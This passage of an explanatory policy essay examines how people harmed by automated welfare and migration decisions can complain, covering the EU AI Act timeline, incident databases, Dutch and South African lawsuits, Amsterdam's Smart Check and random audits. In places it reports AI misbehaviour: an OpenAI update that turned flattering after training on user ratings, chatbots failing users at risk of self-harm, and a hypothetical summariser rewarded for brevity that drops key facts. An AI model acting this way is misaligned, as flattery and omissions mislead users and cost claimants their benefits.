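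She can appeal in the usual way and may well win, but that would fix only her own case. To prevent the same error in other cases, someone who can change the model, or stop the office from using it, has to find out what went wrong.

### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, which include deciding who gets public benefits, examining visa and asylum applications, and several kinds of police work. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act. Their name comes from product safety law, where it refers to the officials who check whether goods on sale meet the rules.

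Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to one of these authorities. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, a law firm's copy of the provision, covers "any natural or legal person". It doesn't require complainants to be EU citizens, to live in the EU or to have suffered harm themselves. The nurse from Accra could complain if an EU country refused her a visa, and a charity could complain in its own name when the people affected don't know that a model was involved.

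The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, but the article doesn't require it to answer the complainant or rule on the case. EU data protection law, by contrast, requires authorities to report the progress and outcome of each complaint, and complainants can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation that amended the Act in July. The regulation puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of some systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into one of these systems, the office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. The office may also act on an individual's complaint, but it has no deadline for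 replying.

There is a reasonable argument for not requiring authorities to reply to everyone who complains. A complaint about a dangerous toaster alerts the authority, whose job is to get the toaster off the market rather than settle the owner's claim. Replying to everyone would leave less time for inspections. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* calls individuals' complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement, and the authorities can obtain documentation, data sets and source code and ask for corrections. The cleaner's complaint might therefore get the summaries fixed for everybody, which her appeal probably would not, but it wouldn't get her any money.

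She would also need to know that the office had used a model, and that the Act covered it. Once the high-risk rules apply, agencies must tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. But the supplier could argue that summarising a file is a "preparatory task", which the Act can exempt from the high-risk rules unless the system profiles people. Claimants' lawyers would presumably reply that condensing someone's medical history is profiling. A supplier that claimed the exemption would have to write down its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system.

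Software that only executes rules written by people probably isn't AI under the Act. Robodebt's averaging would therefore have fallen outside it, and the British visa streaming tool probably would have too.

### When the rules start

The amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, six days before they were due to apply.

| What applies | From |
|---|---|
| Right to complain to a market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 |
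| Requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as benefits, migration and policing | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| The same requirements for systems that public authorities already use by then, unless someone significantly redesigns them sooner | 2 August 2030 |
| Requirements for older AI components of the EU's large migration and police databases | End of 2030 |

Lawmakers gave their reasons in the preamble, which is on EUR-Lex: technical standards were late, and some countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard for high-risk systems came out in October 2026.

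The 16-month delay also exempts more systems until 2030, because the grace period covers those in use before the requirements begin. A benefits office that installs its summarising model in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply. In the meantime, the cleaner has the right to complain, but very few rules apply that a complaint could cite. The bans are already in force, but they don't cover careless summaries.

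*EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, puts the large databases last, in December 2030. Most of the people in them are from outside the EU, including visa applicants, asylum seekers and travellers. The late date fits the claim that automated decisions get less scrutiny when the people affected have little political voice, though huge shared databases are also slow to change for technical reasons.

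### Explanations and impact assessments

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation if they are subject to a decision based on a high-risk system's output and it seriously and adversely affects them. They can ask the agency what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists the exceptions, which include restrictions under EU or national law. Governments seem most likely to restrict the right for policing and borders.

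The cleaner might get a letter saying that a model summarised her documents and an official then made the decision. The letter would be accurate but wouldn't help her. If the office sent her the summary, she could quickly find the missing sentence. The Act doesn't make clear whether she would get the letter or the summary.

The starting date of the right to an explanation is also unclear. The right itself hasn't been postponed, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and that definition has been postponed. The grace period seems to exclude older public systems from the right until 2030.

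Impact assessments are meant to catch problems earlier. Before using a high-risk system, a public body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, how people will oversee it, and how complaints will work. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. The 2026 amendments require the AI Office to produce a questionnaire for these assessments and let public bodies refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating them.

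A good assessment would cover what happens when a summary leaves something out, but agencies don't have to ask any claimants. The preamble to the Act only suggests involving representatives of the affected groups where appropriate.

Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask to see the paperwork. Under the amendments, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must supply the documents without undue delay and get them from the agency if necessary. They also keep any power they already had to ask the agency directly. An equality body can make a request without waiting for the cleaner to complain, provided it has some reason to look at her benefits office.

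### A register that visa applicants can't read

Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. For benefits software, most of the entry is public, including a summary of the impact assessment. A welfare group could use the database to find out which offices had bought the summarising model, then ask those offices' clients about it.

The entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into "a secure non-public section" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 49*) that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Agencies in these areas can also skip some fields, including the description of the data a system uses and how it works, according to *Annex II* by the civil liberties group Statewatch. They don't have to file the summary of the impact assessment either.

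Statewatch argues in *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* that the EU's AI Act will make it "extremely difficult" to supervise AI in policing and migration, and says that police forces have claimed credit for many of its exemptions. Authorities who can read the register should still be able to supervise these systems, but supervision that starts with a complaint is harder because a refugee charity can't look up which systems each ministry uses.

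Police and border agencies have a good reason to keep some details secret, as the Home Office does with its risk profiles, but a weaker reason to hide that a system exists. The Home Office has let its inspectors publish the name and purpose of CARS, its current visa routing system, and the number of applications it routes as complex. This doesn't seem to have helped anyone get a visa dishonestly.

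### Migrants' data rights and complaint offices

Britain is outside the AI Act, so someone who suspects that Home Office software has flagged them would normally start with data protection law. That law entitles people, including those abroad, to see the data an organisation holds about them. The immigration exemption in the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the Home Office refuse a request when answering it would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control. In 2019 it used the exemption on about 60% of requests.

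The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, and the3million, which speaks for EU citizens in Britain, challenged the exemption in court. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found it unlawful because the legislation lacked proper safeguards. The government rewrote the exemption, and in 2023 the court found the new version also inadequate. Since 2024 the Home Office has had to consider each request separately, weigh the person's interests, record its reasons and normally tell the person that it has relied on the exemption.

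The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires organisations to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days and tell people the outcome, which is better than the EU AI Act's complaint procedure. But an exemption can still prevent migrants from seeing their data, so they have to guess what to complain about.

In the United States, migrants could complain, without being citizens, to three offices inside the Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement. One handled civil rights, one detention, and one visa and citizenship applications. The civil rights office couldn't award compensation, but it could investigate and recommend policy changes, so it was more a way to correct systemic problems than a way to appeal individual decisions. It had also helped oversee the department's use of face recognition.

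In March 2025 the department dismissed nearly all the staff of the three offices, saying they got in the way of immigration enforcement. Advocacy groups sued. That May the department told the court that the offices still existed and would carry out their legal duties with far fewer people. Migrants could still file complaints, but there was much less chance that anyone would investigate them.

Schneider and Ingram would probably have expected this, since the offices served an unpopular group with few votes. But the department's reason may well be true, because investigating complaints about an agency usually slows it down.

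### Laws that wait for a catastrophe

Some newer laws require a few developers of the most advanced AI models to report incidents to the government. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law, and New York's from 2027, as capturing only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California also lets members of the public send reports. The cleaner could send one, but her refusal wouldn't count as one of these incidents, even if the same model had dropped a sentence from 10,000 other files.

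These laws were a response to fears about the most powerful models, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not regulating welfare. But they do affect what officials can learn. A state could have a working system for reporting AI incidents and learn nothing from it about welfare benefits.

The EU's reporting duty is wider. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and these can include breaches of the legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a benefits model might therefore count, but a sentence missing from one file probably would not, at least until someone showed a pattern. Mengesha and colleagues add that these reports go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

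### Six filters

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, but Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event has to pass before it appears there. The filters apply to the cleaner as follows.

| Filter | What has to happen | The cleaner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone could detect it | She knows about the refusal but not the missing sentence |
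| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | The letter doesn't mention a model, so she blames the caseworker, or her doctor |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The office keeps its decision but may not keep the summary |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | It sits in a confidential file unless a lawyer or journalist takes an interest |
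| Capture | The database picks up the report | One of its contributors has to come across a story in a local paper |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | It would fit easily |

The first two filters are much like naming and blaming, the early steps towards a dispute. The later ones depend mostly on other people. An affected person could work out what had happened, win an appeal and tell friends about it without the case being entered in the database.

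Mengesha and colleagues think the biases at different stages multiply one another. In their view, the incidents most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and obviously about AI, and happen to English-speaking people with resources who complain loudly, such as when an American chatbot's shocking answer goes viral. Bias cases that reach the courts have a moderate chance, and slow, scattered harm to marginal or remote groups has the lowest chance. Their example of such harm is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever describing the pattern.

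This ranking places the cleaner near the bottom. It is a plausible judgment rather than a measurement, because nobody has a list of the incidents that were left out.

#### Who sends the reports in

When Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of those submissions (84%), an average of about 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934.

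Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because one covers submissions and the other covers published incidents.

The small group of volunteers who submit reports mostly send in news stories they happen to read, and very few report something that happened to them. Newsrooms' choices about what to cover therefore matter more than the volunteers' choices about what to submit. Agarwal and Nene found that the most common sources were American and British outlets, with the Guardian first. Systems from Tesla, Facebook and Google appeared most often, and no government agency was in the top seven, though one of the seven entries was "unknown". In a second database, which records countries, 47% of incidents were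 about the United States alone.

Some official systems do appear in incident databases. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but it is recorded as a single incident, as a chatbot's rude answer would be. Counting entries to see which uses of AI do the most harm will therefore underestimate the ones that harm many people in the same way.

#### Two entries and 2.4 million conversations

An example from outside government shows how much harm a database can miss. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations with users who came to them for support in 2024, and in 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

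The researchers could make these estimates because OpenAI had published the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week and how often its models respond to them as intended. They combined these figures with data on how many people use chatbots, and assumed that other companies' products behave like OpenAI's. The estimates are rough, but they separate growth in the number of these conversations from changes in how well chatbots respond. The conversations roughly tripled while bad responses rose only about 1.7 times, so the chatbots were getting safer per conversation even as the total harm grew.

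Someone could similarly ask how many people lost money in a year because the model left something out when it summarised their benefits claims. To answer that, the benefits office would have to publish how many claims the model summarised and how often checks against the original files found an important omission. Without figures like these, someone following the researchers' method would decline to give an estimate. The researchers treat the lack of an estimate as a finding, which is sensible because an empty database would otherwise look like a good record.

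Nobody has to act on an entry in these databases, but researchers, journalists and officials use them to decide what to worry about. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk, in places such as banks, consultancies, universities, governments and charities, and most wanted to know which harms were growing. If benefit errors rarely get past the filters, those people won't hear whether such errors are growing.

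### A city's algorithm register

A local register of algorithms has the advantage that someone at city hall has already done the detecting and attributing. The Netherlands has gone further with these registers than most countries. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026), by a team from the university in Delft, is a study of one unnamed Dutch city's register.

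The register lists 18 systems in use. The researchers chose Avola, which caseworkers use to judge whether people qualify for welfare. Avola applies rules taken from the law and doesn't learn from data, so the AI Act may well not cover it, but the city still classes it as high risk. The entry describes the data Avola uses and how to complain. According to the entry, caseworkers make the final decision and the city has assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights.

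Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city, two for municipal ombudsmen and two for campaign groups. Six of them spent three hours drawing maps of how Avola worked and who was responsible for what, starting from the register entry. The researchers then used the maps to work out how things could go wrong.

The city's staff mainly added political bodies missing from the register, such as the city council, while the campaigners and the ombudsmen's staff raised many questions. One campaigner could not tell from the register how the city would deal with a complaint in practice. Another wanted to know what was in the incident reports sent to the company supplying Avola, and whether they covered people's cases or only technical logs. An ombudsman's researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

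The city let the researchers read its assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, which the register mentions but doesn't publish. They found no evidence in it that Avola violated anyone's rights. One question in the assessment was how the city measures errors. The answer was that errors do happen, but so marginally "that no number can be attached to it". The city can't really know that errors are marginal if it doesn't count them.

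Complaints go to the relevant department and then to the caseworker who handled the case. The researchers think the city may deal with them one by one and never look for a pattern. They did not establish this, and a study of one tool in one city could not show that it is common. But the mistake would be easy to make, because a caseworker can correct one person's claim and have no particular reason to wonder how many others had the same problem. Officials at the department responsible for Robodebt also treated hundreds of lost tribunal cases one by one, without looking for a pattern.

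The city also lacked the capacity to involve campaigners or residents in its impact assessment, which matters as the EU makes such assessments compulsory. The study didn't include any welfare claimants. The researchers deliberately talked to people who act for them instead, and encouraged cities to involve ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners more, because these people can use the information in a register. The ombudsmen's staff had doubts about the mapping. One pointed out that the contact between caseworker and resident was the only human link on the map, and another said that ombudsmen care more about how a person is affected than about how the system works.

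### Ratings from the caseworker's desk

The company that built the model is best placed to fix the summaries. Suppose the product the benefits office bought has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each summary, but only the caseworker can see the buttons.

Suppose the office summarises 1,000 claims in a month and 50 of the summaries leave out something important. Caseworkers check one summary in ten against the original file, so they notice about five of the omissions and mark those summaries down. They also mark down 60 summaries for being too long. The developer receives about 65 complaints, and 60 of them are about length.

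If the developer uses these ratings to improve the model, the summaries will get shorter and the ratings will go up, but more sentences will probably go missing. The cleaner's summary may have received a thumbs-up for being short and clear. A longer one would have taken the caseworker five minutes, but the cleaner could lose the benefit because hers was short.

User ratings can have a large effect on a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it had become absurdly flattering. Their complaints led the company to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training, and that this had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery.

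Those users could see what was wrong on their screens, but the cleaner never sees the summary. She could write to the developer only if she knew which company it was.

Ratings from a government office may not reach the developer's training data, because OpenAI and Anthropic both say that by default they don't train on data from business customers. This helps protect claimants' medical records, which are in the files. But the developer will probably hear about faults only through the customer's support contract, and the person using it is likely to be an IT manager reporting technical problems such as slow loading times.

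### Who took part in developers' consultations

Developers sometimes ask the public how their models should behave. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked about 1,000 people from a range of countries to judge sample answers to sensitive questions, then compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. The judgments mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and decided against changing others.

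Anthropic ran a much bigger exercise in late 2025, when it invited people who use its Claude models to tell an AI interviewer what they hoped for and feared from AI. In 2026 it published an account of about 81,000 of these interviews. This was research into what users think, and Anthropic didn't present it as a way of deciding rules for the model.

OpenAI's exercise is the clearer case of public input leading to changes, though they were modest. Both companies asked people about AI as something they might use themselves. Some participants were presumably on benefits, but neither company set out to find people whom an agency had assessed with the help of a model. Such people might have raised different points. For example, a panel of disability claimants would very likely say that a summary of a medical file should list the documents it leaves out, which would rarely occur to someone who uses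 a chatbot to plan holidays.

*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit meant to get companies that build high-risk systems to consult the people affected, minority groups in particular. It guides product managers through this consultation and through setting up a procedure for complaints after launch. The researchers designed it with an industry partner because studies show that people in the industry seldom use such toolkits. It is not yet known whether they will use this one.

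### Whether the agency is the right address

A developer could fairly say that the cleaner should complain to the benefits office instead. The developer can't see her file and shouldn't be able to. It doesn't know the benefit rules, can't reopen her claim, and can't tell a claimant whose summary is missing a sentence from one with a weak case. The benefits office chose the model, decided that caseworkers could rely on summaries, and has a legal duty to get her claim right. The AI Act similarly makes the agency responsible for explaining the decision.

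This seems right for her own claim, since it would be odd and a little alarming if a software company could overrule a benefits office. But the argument doesn't settle who should find out that the model drops sentences, because the agency may not have enough cases to notice.

Suppose 20 agencies each use the model for 2,000 claims a year, and it leaves out something important in one file out of 200. Each agency makes ten bad decisions a year. If one in ten of the people affected appeals and wins, each agency loses one appeal a year, which looks like an isolated mistake. If the agencies reported these appeals to the developer, it would see 20 a year, all involving the same fault. People have proposed ways to pool such reports.

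From December 2027, the AI Act will require agencies to monitor their high-risk systems and tell the provider about problems where relevant. Providers will have to collect and analyse information about how their systems perform in use, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to analyse it. The Dutch city already sends incident reports to Avola's supplier, but the campaigners couldn't find out what was in them.

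A report from the benefits office would help the developer only if it included the reason the cleaner won. Tribunals usually record that the medical evidence supported the claim, so someone at the office would have to compare the summary with the hospital letter to find the mismatch.

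## Ways to hear people who do not complain

Most people in the cleaner's position will never win an appeal, let alone get the software fixed, but others can help. Organisations can sue, officials can consult claimants before using a system, auditors can check decisions that nobody has disputed, and an administrator can pool scattered reports to look for a pattern.

### Organisations that sue

People could hardly complain about SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, because they didn't know when it had flagged them. For each project, public bodies such as the tax office, the police and local councils agreed on a secret risk model and sent their records to a central bureau. The bureau replaced names with codes, checked the records against the model, restored the names of anyone who looked suspicious and passed those files to the social affairs ministry. The government gave a few examples of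 suspicious signs, such as a bank balance that rose sharply within a year.

The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State both criticised the plan in 2014 because it hardly limited the data officials could use. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021) that the government largely ignored the criticism and parliament passed the law without debate.

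In 2018 a group of organisations, including human rights lawyers, privacy campaigners and the national council that represents benefit clients, sued the state. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the country's largest trade union heard about the case through a publicity campaign and a talk show, and joined that July.

The court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. It accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found SyRI too opaque for anyone to verify that it struck a fair balance. It noted that officials had used SyRI only in poor districts. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. Because the organisations challenged the law itself, they didn't need to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged.

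The victory was narrow. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a similar system could survive if the government were more open about it. The court also declined to make the government disclose its risk models or destroy the data, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands*, so the people SyRI had flagged still could not find out why it had flagged them. The state gave up little, since SyRI had apparently never found much fraud.

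#### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for working-age adults with almost no income. It now pays about 8 million people R370 a month, roughly $20. People must apply online, and software checks every month whether government databases show another income and whether more than R624 has come into their bank account.

The bank check doesn't account for the purpose of a payment. If a man sends his sister R700 towards their mother's funeral, the software can count it as her income and refuse her that month's grant. The databases can also be out of date. In court, the grant's critics cited a 2021 estimate that the state was wrongly rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

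Applicants could appeal, but the rules barred new evidence. If an old record listed someone as employed, they could not send a letter showing that the job had ended. People without a phone or internet access might never apply, so they would have no refusal to appeal.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, sued the government. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the North Gauteng High Court ruled for them in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. He struck down the online-only rule, the bank and database checks, and the ban on new evidence, and ordered the government to find out why 10% to 15% of approved applicants were not receiving their money each month. Officials accepted that more than 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for 10.5 million, and Twala concluded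 that they kept using the bank check to reduce the number of recipients.

The government appealed. *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) describes the hearing in August 2026. The government's lawyers put the cost of the claimants' demands at R93 billion to R139 billion a year. Eight million payments of R370 a month cost about R36 billion a year. The lawyers also said that processing some 15 million people by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". One judge asked why people who could not afford a cellphone couldn't get help at an office instead.

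The appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, 22 months after the claimants won. According to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026), the Treasury has insisted that a planned permanent income support policy wait for the judgment. The Treasury also doubts that the country can afford it, so the policy might have stalled anyway.

Earlier lawsuits over the same grant worked faster. In June 2020, a month after payments began, a court ordered the government to stop excluding asylum seekers, who cannot vote. In 2022 the government cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The civil society organisation Black Sash sued that June, and the government settled by raising the limit to R624. These cases concerned who qualified, which ministers could change by rewriting a rule, while much of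 Twala's order would require running the grant differently.

#### Who chooses the cause

Lawyers and campaigners may pursue their own aims instead of those of the people they represent. In his 1976 article *Serving Two Masters*, the American legal scholar Derrick Bell argued that civil rights lawyers kept seeking racially balanced schools when many of the Black parents they represented cared more about better teaching.

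The SyRI coalition wanted a legal precedent against risk profiling. People whom investigators visited because of SyRI might have preferred an apology or compensation, which the case could not provide. When JCWI sued over the visa streaming tool, refused applicants may also have cared more about their own visas than about how the Home Office sorted future applications.

There is better evidence from South Africa that the organisations and the people affected wanted the same things. The Institute for Economic Justice says 79 grant applicants gave affidavits, and the case covered practical problems such as missing payments as well as the institute's larger aim of raising the grant.

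An organisation with members can still represent them badly, as the subpostmasters' federation did when it defended Horizon. It may matter more that the people affected can object to what is done in their name. Members of the Robodebt class action could object, and the government raised its offer after two of them did.

The risk also depends on what the organisation asks for. People who never heard of the case lose little if the organisation wins an order ending the use of a faulty system, but they may lose the right to sue for more if it settles their claims for money.

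### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer welfare model, called Smart Check, and consulted benefit recipients about it. The model was meant to screen new applications and pick out those that needed investigation, a job caseworkers already did. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025, after the city gave them unusual access.

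The city had learned from Rotterdam. Its model used only 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, age, nationality and postcode. The model also let staff see how much each input added to a score. The team trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

Tests showed that the first version still wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities more often than others. Leaving out nationality doesn't prevent this, because other inputs can be related to it. The team then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

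A made-up example illustrates a standard way to do this. Officials investigated 400 people from group X and found a problem in 200 cases (50%). They investigated 600 people from group Y and found a problem in 180 cases (30%). The overall rate is 38%.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, problem found | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |
| X, nothing found | 200 | 1.24 | 248 |
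| Y, problem found | 180 | 1.27 | 228 |
| Y, nothing found | 420 | 0.89 | 372 |

After weighting, the rate is 38% in both groups (152 of 400 and 228 of 600), so a model trained on these cases is less likely to treat signs of belonging to X as suspicious. The weighting is sensible if officials used to investigate X more harshly, but it hides a real difference if X did have more problems.

The Amsterdam model looked much fairer after reweighting, and in 2023 the city tried it on about 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at picking the applications that deserved investigation. It was also biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The team had tuned the model on people whom officials had chosen to investigate, and the live applicants were probably a different mix. The city shelved the project that November,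 after spending about €500,000 on it and another €35,000 on consultants.

#### What the council of recipients said

Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates, advises the city on welfare. Its members opposed Smart Check before the pilot. They objected to the very idea of screening applicants for wrongdoing because they thought it started from distrust, and better fairness statistics did not answer that objection. The city ran the pilot anyway and eventually dropped Smart Check because of the results.

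The council therefore had little political voice on this question. The city listened and may have tested the model more carefully because it expected criticism. But if the pilot had gone well, the council's objection would presumably have made no difference.

A veto would be hard to justify, though, because the council is a small unelected group and other residents have a legitimate interest in welfare going to the right people. The council could instead have the right to a published reply from the city to each objection, or the right to order an independent test. It could also help decide in advance what result would count as failure. The British advances model could pass one fairness test and fail another, and people who have been through an investigation are well placed to say which kind of unfairness is worse.

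Advice can achieve little without such powers, as Australia shows. In 2023 its parliament gave a legal basis to the Economic Inclusion Advisory Committee, a group of economists, union representatives and welfare advocates whose reports the government must publish before the budget. The committee has repeatedly called for a large rise in unemployment benefit, and the government has granted a small one. Publishing the advice does at least make it awkward for ministers to claim they were unaware of it.

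### Checking decisions at random

An auditor who checks decisions at random can find errors that nobody complained about. In the earlier example, complaints made group A look worse off than group B, although group B suffered five times as many errors. An auditor who checked 300 random decisions from each group would find about 30 errors in group B and 6 in group A.

An auditor can learn a lot from a small random sample of decisions. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%.

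Checking 600 files at three hours each would take 1,800 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time auditor. That is cheap for a system that makes a million decisions. Some other costs are harder to measure:

- A file may not contain what the claimant would have said, so the auditor sometimes has to contact people, who may find this frightening.
- A group that makes up 1% of claimants will supply only about ten cases in a random sample of 1,000. Auditors have to sample such groups more heavily, which is possible only if the agency records who belongs to them.
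- The audit produces an error rate that journalists and lawyers can quote, so agencies have a reason not to want one.

A good audit would sample refusals, abandoned applications and people whom the system flagged but eventually paid, and officials would have to take errors in all three groups equally seriously. American states check about 50,000 food assistance cases a year, and the federal government penalises states that pay too many families the wrong amount. The states also sample refusals, but they face no such penalty for wrongly refusing families. They therefore have a reason to ask for more paperwork, even though some eligible families will give up.

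A good sample helps only if someone acts on the findings. Robodebt went ahead despite officials' 2014 check of income averaging, and the inspectors who questioned the visa streaming tool could only make recommendations.

#### Nine years of scrutiny in Allegheny County

Few welfare systems have had as much outside scrutiny as Allegheny County's child welfare tool, which scores each report of neglect from 1 to 20. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compared it with five other American systems and coded each on six features: whether it did what officials said it was for, how well appeals worked, how firmly the law entrenched it, where human judgment came in, what officials measured and who was harmed by errors.

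| System | Outside pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny child welfare | Two rounds of commissioned evaluation, an academic audit, national journalism, federal civil rights scrutiny | None of the six features changed in nine years |
| Michigan unemployment fraud | Lawsuits, a state supreme court ruling, new laws | The state had falsely accused about 40,000 people, and agreed to a $20 million settlement |
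| New York unemployment fraud | A critical state audit, and a bill that failed | An emergency tool became permanent |
| Illinois Medicaid plan assignment | Almost none | The state extended it to about 80% of recipients |
| Washington support for young people leaving foster care | Two supportive laws | It remained a way of offering help |
| Los Angeles homelessness prevention | Continuing outside evaluation | It did not become more punitive |

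Dedyaev found no correlation between how much outside pressure a system faced and how much it changed. The Allegheny tool received the most scrutiny but stayed the same, and the Illinois system expanded with hardly any. Michigan changed its system when courts and legislators forced it to.

The evidence has weaknesses. Dedyaev chose the six cases to illustrate different parts of a theory and did all the coding alone. He describes Michigan's system as a product of the pandemic, although it dates from 2013. The coding is also coarse. He notes that Allegheny began to publicise more supportive results but still counts no feature as changed.

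Scrutiny may also have prevented changes for the worse. Allegheny's staff kept discretion over which families to investigate, and published figures show that they overrode the tool. One academic study found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when a technical fault had produced a wrong score. Outsiders could check this only because the county shared its data. However, parents still cannot appeal against a score, and families still bear the burden of unnecessary investigations. The auditors could inform the county but could not make it change either of these things.

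### Pooling reports

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a general way to pool people's reports, which they first set out in 2025. It has three parts:

1. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves.
3. Certain patterns lead the administrator to act, for example by warning the public, withdrawing a version of the system or preparing a lawsuit.

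The administrator can be the company that makes the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a charity or regulator. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so the evidence comes from other fields. American vaccine regulators look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several this way. The US consumer finance regulator mostly forwards complaints to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from the pooled complaints, though the regulator says complaints help it decide where to look.

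FairFare is closer to the automated systems discussed here. It collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, and drivers have used the statistics to organise and win new legislation. But unlike the cleaner, the drivers knew that software was involved and could see each fare.

The proposal could easily miss people like her. In one of its examples, software writes up doctors' appointments and healthcare workers report the errors. Patients have more to lose from a wrong note, but may never read it. Dai and colleagues do allow for reports from people affected by a system they don't use. For a benefits office, this would mean telling every refused claimant that a model had summarised their file, sending them the summary and asking what was missing.

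Quiet groups would still report less, but random checks could correct for this. Suppose an office makes 100,000 decisions, and an auditor finds errors in 60 out of a random 1,000. The office has then made about 6,000 errors. If it has received 240 justified reports, the reporting rate is 240 ÷ 6,000, or 4%. Repeating the calculation for each group would give the administrator reporting rates that can't be worked out from reports alone. Dai and colleagues suggest checking some of the reports, but checking people who did not report would be more useful here.

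Someone also has to pay for the scheme. Dai and colleagues note that outside projects often depend on grants and then disappear, as happened to a browser extension called UberCheats. An agency or developer could pay more reliably but could also ignore or hide the results. An ombudsman with a permanent budget might run the scheme better, provided agencies had to reply to its findings.

### Publishing rulings

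When a tribunal publishes its rulings, one person's complaint can help others. If Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal had published its first-tier decisions, people who received Robodebt letters could have used the arguments that had won. The Robodebt royal commission recommended publishing these decisions, along with other ways to give claimants more of a voice.

| What Holmes recommended | What has happened |
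|---|---|
| Consult the main advocacy groups before changing the welfare system | The government accepted this as a policy, not a legal duty |
| Consider the public value of legal aid when deciding its funding | Governments agreed on $3.9 billion for legal help over five years from July 2025, an increase |
| Publish first-tier tribunal decisions | Partly done: the new tribunal must publish those with significant conclusions of law |
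| Bring back a council to watch over the whole system of reviewing government decisions | Done when the new tribunal opened in October 2024 |
| Create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and consider a body to monitor and audit them | The framework was still missing in March 2026 |

The changes to the tribunal have gone furthest, perhaps because the government was replacing it anyway. They help people who appeal and people who later read the rulings. The missing framework would do more for people who never appeal, especially if it came with an auditor.

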